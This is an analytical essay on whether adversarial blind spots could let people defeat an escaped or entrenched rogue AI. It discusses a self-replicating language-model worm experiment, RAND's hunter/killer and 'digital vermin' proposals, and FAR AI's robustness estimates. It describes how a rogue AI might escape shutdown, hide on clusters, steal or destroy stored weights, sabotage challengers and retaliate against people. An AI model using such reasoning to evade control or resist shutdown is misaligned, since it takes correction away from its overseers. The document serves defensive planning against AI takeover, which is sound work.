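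| The AI has retrained itself, and no outside copy exists | Uncertain. The weights may stay the same for months, but outsiders can't tell when they change. | Poor. Only the live AI can answer, and it may notice the probe or give a false answer. | Unlimited on older versions. Few against the live AI, which can repair a flaw after one attack. | Weaker. Test networks remain, but nobody can put the current AI in them. |
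| The AI also controls computing and communications | Unknown. It may avoid retraining, but it can change its tactics at any time. | Almost none. People can watch what it does, but probing it could expose them. | Perhaps one live attempt, after small-scale practice on old models if anyone kept them. | Little. The AI can change the rules, and a large simulator would need computers that it controls. |

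### While people still hold the weights

A limited version of this situation already exists in the laboratory. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, around a language model whose weights anyone can download. The worm runs the model on the graphics processors of machines it has taken over and uses it to devise a separate attack for each new target. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, across 15 week-long experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm gained privileged access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers did not try to make the worm hard to detect.

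In a 2026 incident outside the laboratory, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents went rogue but did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on. *On the loose*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes this point but says agents that do such things can be expected sooner or later. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says there is "no single off switch" once an agent is copying itself across other people's machines.

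People who could no longer shut an AI down might still have a copy of its weights. They could study that copy more closely than Wang and colleagues studied KataGo, because Wang's team had ruled out using KataGo's weights. With the weights, people could calculate which inputs would mislead the copy most, and look inside the network for signs that it had recognised a test.

The copy would be less useful if the live AI had changed. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes an imagined model that flees its developers because it considers designing its own successor too risky. For the reasons Salib gives, such an AI might keep its original weights for a long time, but its knowledge could still grow. The worm, for example, used public security notices to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training ended. Errors of judgement are therefore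 more likely than gaps in knowledge to persist in the live AI, so a challenger should look for those errors in the stored copy.

A challenger would practise on test networks like the one Guan and colleagues built, and this would be slow. The Go adversary played about a million games. Running a million week-long trials in a year would take more than 19,000 such networks. A challenger could practise short parts of an attack much faster, but the ring exploit against KataGo took a hundred moves or more to set up, and an equally long plan against an AI would need full-length trials.

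A failed live attempt would be a setback, since the surviving copies could warn the others. But people would still have their data centres and could try again. They could also stop the worm from spreading with ordinary defences such as patching software, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and dividing networks into separate parts. At this stage, a challenger has the best conditions for finding an exploit, but people also have the most alternatives to using one.

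The AI would find it hard to stop people from training a challenger on computers with no outside connection. But if the builders used copies of the escaped model to write code or grade the challenger's work, those copies could sabotage the project.

The challenger could also be misaligned. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that most plans for aligning a powerful AI rely on helper AIs to train or check it. A challenger trained to find flaws in other AIs would be unusually able to fool these helpers.

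### After the AI has retrained itself

Once the AI has retrained itself, the stored weights are from an older version. People could still use them to make stand-ins for the current version by retraining the old model in, say, 20 plausible ways, then look for an exploit that works on all 20. If they started with no idea of the exploit's success rate, the standard estimate of the chance that it would work on another version made in the same way is 21/22, or about 95%.

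The real AI would differ from these versions because it would have chosen its own training, perhaps to remove the flaws that people were most likely to look for. It could also read any published work on how to find those flaws. So 95% is too optimistic, though an exploit that still works after 20 kinds of retraining is a much better candidate than one that works only on the original.

People might also recover a current copy. When the worm runs its model on a stolen machine, the machine's owner can disconnect the machine and keep the weights. Any AI that spreads this way becomes harder to shut down with each new machine, but also gives its opponents another chance to capture a copy. Hardware that encrypts data during use would reduce this risk, but most machines an AI could steal would not have it set up to protect the AI's weights.

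An AI that wanted to keep its weights secret would do better to stay on a few hidden clusters of computers. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has analysed how rogue AIs might replicate. It thinks authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down such clusters if the agents running them were as skilled as cybersecurity experts. METR's researchers disagree about whether agents with only the minimum necessary abilities would ever reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 H100 AI chips. An AI in hiding might therefore be short of computing power, and would also find it harder to act in the world.

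A challenger without a captured copy of the AI would have to test each exploit on the live AI. A failed attempt could reveal both the flaw and how the challenger found it, and the AI could repair the flaw before the next attempt. People could still train challengers in their own data centres. To stop them, the AI would have to break in, cut the power or frighten the owners, perhaps by retaliating for each failed attack.

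### RAND's proposals for using AI against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined what the United States could do at short notice, alone if necessary, against a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people often propose drastic responses without asking whether they would work.

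Two of the three options he considers attack the infrastructure the AI depends on. High-altitude nuclear explosions could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 of them, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread but leave it on machines it already occupied, and the internet has too many separate connections for anyone to cut them all.

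The third option is to release AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer uses "tools" to mean narrow systems with little or no ability to pursue their own goals, and describes two kinds.

**Digital vermin** would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Vermeer compares them to malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, except that their calculations would be useless. They would need to:

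1. break into new systems and stay there;
2. modify themselves well enough to live on unfamiliar machines and compete with the rogue AI;
3. ideally, contain a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards.

Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume that people could meet the first requirement, because a rogue AI that had spread worldwide would already have shown that such hacking was possible. This assumes that the AI had not secured the machines it took over. He is unsure about the second requirement, because a sufficiently capable AI could adapt faster than the vermin and wipe them out. The kill switch is optional because the rogue AI might find it and use it.

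**Hunter/killer AI** would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it. It would need the same hacking ability, enough skill to defeat an adaptive opponent with a lot of computing power, and either human control or goals aligned with people's. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict, because human control or guardrails could leave the hunter/killer too restricted to beat a rogue AI that has no such restrictions.

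People could give the hunter/killer AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal processing power one machine at a time. Vermeer thinks this advantage in computing could outweigh the restrictions on the hunter/killer, assuming that an AI's capability depends on how much computing it can use.

Hunter/killers could succeed without catching every copy of a rogue AI, but only if they delete copies faster than the AI replaces them. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days. If copies are deleted after five days on average, each leaves an average of half a successor, and 10,000 copies shrink to about one after 13 generations. If deletion takes 20 days, each leaves two, and ten copies become about 10,000 after ten generations. Even if the hunter/killers delete copies fast enough, a copy that stayed hidden and made no others could outlast the campaign.

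Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work than the other two options but calls them "highly speculative". When he wrote, they were little more than concepts, and he judged it too early to determine most of the technical requirements for digital vermin. Nobody knows whether either tool could beat a sophisticated AI, and people might lose control of the tools themselves.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built has since made the hacking requirement less speculative. It broke into most of a small network and adapted its attack to each machine, as a hunter/killer would have to, but no AI was defending those machines. In response to the worm, Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 467* that people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet that act like white blood cells.

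Neither proposal closely resembles the attack on KataGo. Digital vermin would compete for processing power and would not need a blind spot in the rogue AI. The hacking would exploit flaws in ordinary software, which people can study at leisure. A hunter/killer could use a blind spot if it knew of one, but Vermeer assumes that it would win mainly through skill and computing power. The Go results and the doubts about them are therefore only weak evidence about whether these tools would work.

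### When the AI controls the computers

If the AI controlled the data centres, it would have the computing advantage that Vermeer gives the hunter/killer. It could also stop people from training a challenger, which would be their worst problem, because a challenger has to be trained before it can exploit any flaw.

The Go adversary's training used 14% as much computing as KataGo's. If an entrenched AI had trained for three months on 100,000 chips, a challenger that needed the same share would occupy 14,000 chips for three months. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those chips would draw about 20 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from anyone who could read electricity meters. Governments could track AI chips and build location checks into them to keep the chips from terrorists and smugglers. An AI that took over such a tracking system could use it to find a hidden challenger.

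A smaller project might escape notice. According to Clark, the model in the worm fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so people could run a fairly capable AI in a basement. Training a model takes far more computing than running one, but people could start from an old model and train it a little further, as Tseng and colleagues did with some of their Go adversaries.

Finding a flaw would be harder than hiding the computer. People who lived under the AI could watch it every day without setting off a detector, but they would mostly see it in ordinary situations. Years of ordinary games against KataGo never revealed the ring exploit. Finding such a flaw usually requires deliberately putting the target into strange situations, which the AI could notice.

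The best chance may be to search for exploits earlier, while people still have the weights and the data centres. They could choose the exploits most likely to survive retraining and keep them off every networked computer. People can memorise an exploit, as Pelrine did to beat KataGo. Vermeer similarly argues that planning and coordination before an emergency of any kind would give governments options that they could not create once it had begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND rehearsed such decisions, with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

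A secret exploit would get much less testing, because researchers normally test a claimed exploit by publishing it so that others can try it. It would also have to work the first time, because after a failure the AI could destroy the challenger, search for others like it and punish the people involved.

### The entrenched AI has not met the challenger either

KataGo lost partly because it had never played anything like the adversary. An entrenched AI might be equally inexperienced. Outwitting people and ordinary security software would not necessarily prepare it for the methods of an AI built to defeat it.

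This is a good reason to doubt that the AI would be ready for everything, but it does not restore the advantage that the attackers had in Go, where they had practised against KataGo without KataGo practising against them. If neither side has practised, general skill should matter more, and the entrenched AI would probably have more of it. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo won more than nine games in ten against the adversary when neither side had played the other before.

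People have an advantage while they hold the AI's weights, because they can practise against it and it can only guess what they are building. They could lose some of that advantage by building the challenger from the same weights, since the AI has those too and could practise against them. After the AI has retrained itself, both sides have to guess what they will face. An AI that controlled the world's computing could train thousands of mock challengers using the methods people had published, and would be unprepared only for designs it had not thought of.

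The challenger would have flaws too. FAR AI's best guess in 2023 was that a moderately well-resourced attacker could exploit any machine-learning system that does something non-trivial. That is as much a reason to expect blind spots in the challenger as in the entrenched AI, especially since people might have had to build the challenger quickly and could not have tested it against its real opponent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers what might happen if AIs never stop being exploitable. They might constantly attack one another, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree not to attack. Or one AI might gain so large a lead that it could defend itself against all the less capable ones. Even researchers who expect every AI to have flaws therefore think that a large enough lead could protect one, and an entrenched AI would be close to that position.

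### Defending everywhere

A challenger can choose where and when to attack, so the AI has to guard everything it needs. An AI that ran power stations, chip factories and communications networks would have to protect all of them and keep the loyalty of any people it relied on.

This argument is much weaker against an AI that has spread but does not yet govern anything. Such an AI can give up any one machine, while the challenger has to hunt for it everywhere. If a hunter/killer deleted 99.9% of 10,000 copies in a single sweep, ten would remain and could start spreading again. The AI's need to defend everything helps the challenger most once the AI controls a lot, which is also when the challenger has the least chance to practise.

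Even then, one successful attack may not be enough. Under a low standard proposed by FAR AI, an AI is robust if nobody can practically exploit it to cause a catastrophe. An AI could meet this standard even if attackers temporarily diverted most of its resources, as long as the damage was not permanent and they eventually ran out of exploits. An entrenched AI needs to meet only a similar standard to stay in power. It could lose several power stations and rebuild them. To bring it down, a challenger would need a flaw that allowed lasting damage, or several flaws it could exploit before the AI recovered.

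### Using a flaw at the first attempt

A challenger with only one attempt might still succeed if people understood the flaw well enough. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against a customised KataGo are the most encouraging evidence for this.

The evidence from less closely related programs is more mixed. A Go player on Wang and colleagues' team also learned to beat Leela Zero frequently, but only after adapting the strategy through a few games of trial and error. That is far fewer than the adversary's million games, which suggests that understanding can replace nearly all of the practice, but an entrenched AI might not allow even a few games.

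People would also have to recognise the right moment to use the exploit. A Go player can see the whole board, including whether KataGo has built a ring. A challenger might have to act on incomplete reports of what the AI was doing, and the AI could have falsified some of them. A simple plan would help, especially one that let the challenger confirm each step before committing to the next.

### Blind spots as a line of defence

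In March 2023, researchers at FAR AI gave rough, subjective odds for how long AI systems will remain exploitable. They gave a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution), a 45% chance that someone would solve it after that, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. If these estimates are right, the first AIs able to take over would probably still have serious flaws.

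The 45% is less encouraging for a challenger. FAR AI expected transformative AI to speed up research on robustness, partly by automating it. An entrenched AI would have good reason to do that research on itself and might have most of the world's computing power to do it with. On this view, a challenger's chances would be best soon after a takeover and then decline.

In the online discussion of Pelrine's wins in February 2023, one participant expected the first AI capable of a "pivotal act", a single decisive step such as preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI, to have several flaws like KataGo's. The participant suggested that such lasting flaws could serve as a third line of defence for corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. If the AI stopped accepting correction, people could exploit a flaw to stop it.

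To hold a weakness in reserve for emergencies, somebody would have to find it while it was still safe to look, keep the AI from learning about it, and leave it unrepaired. Vermeer's worry about a kill switch in digital vermin applies here too, because anyone who discovered the weakness could exploit it. A criminal or a rival AI could use it against an AI that was behaving well.

Another participant doubted that such flaws would do much to prevent a takeover. They gave what they called the usual response to arguments from adversarial attacks, that an AI can take over the world without being robust to attackers who have its weights and needs only some resistance to those who only see its behaviour. On this view, it matters little that researchers with full access can nearly always find an exploit, because the AI's real opponents would not have that access for long.

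The response is most plausible if the AI has already retrained itself and nobody has a copy. It is weaker while people still have the weights, because they could attack with full knowledge of the network. The AI would have to get through that period without anyone finding and using a serious flaw. An AI planning its escape would therefore have a reason to steal or destroy the stored copies first, which gives people a reason to keep some where it could not reach them.

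The person who started the discussion replied that the argument had never been about exploiting an AI directly. They saw blind spots like KataGo's as some evidence, though not conclusive, that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) falls short of human intelligence in some way that would also show up elsewhere. If so, they argued, the more dramatic takeover scenarios would be less likely.

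That may be a reason to worry less about a takeover, but it gives little reason for hope after one. The flaws of an AI that had already taken power would not have been serious enough to stop it. People and rival AIs would probably have tried the obvious exploits by then, so the remaining flaws would tend to be ones that nobody had found or been in a position to use.
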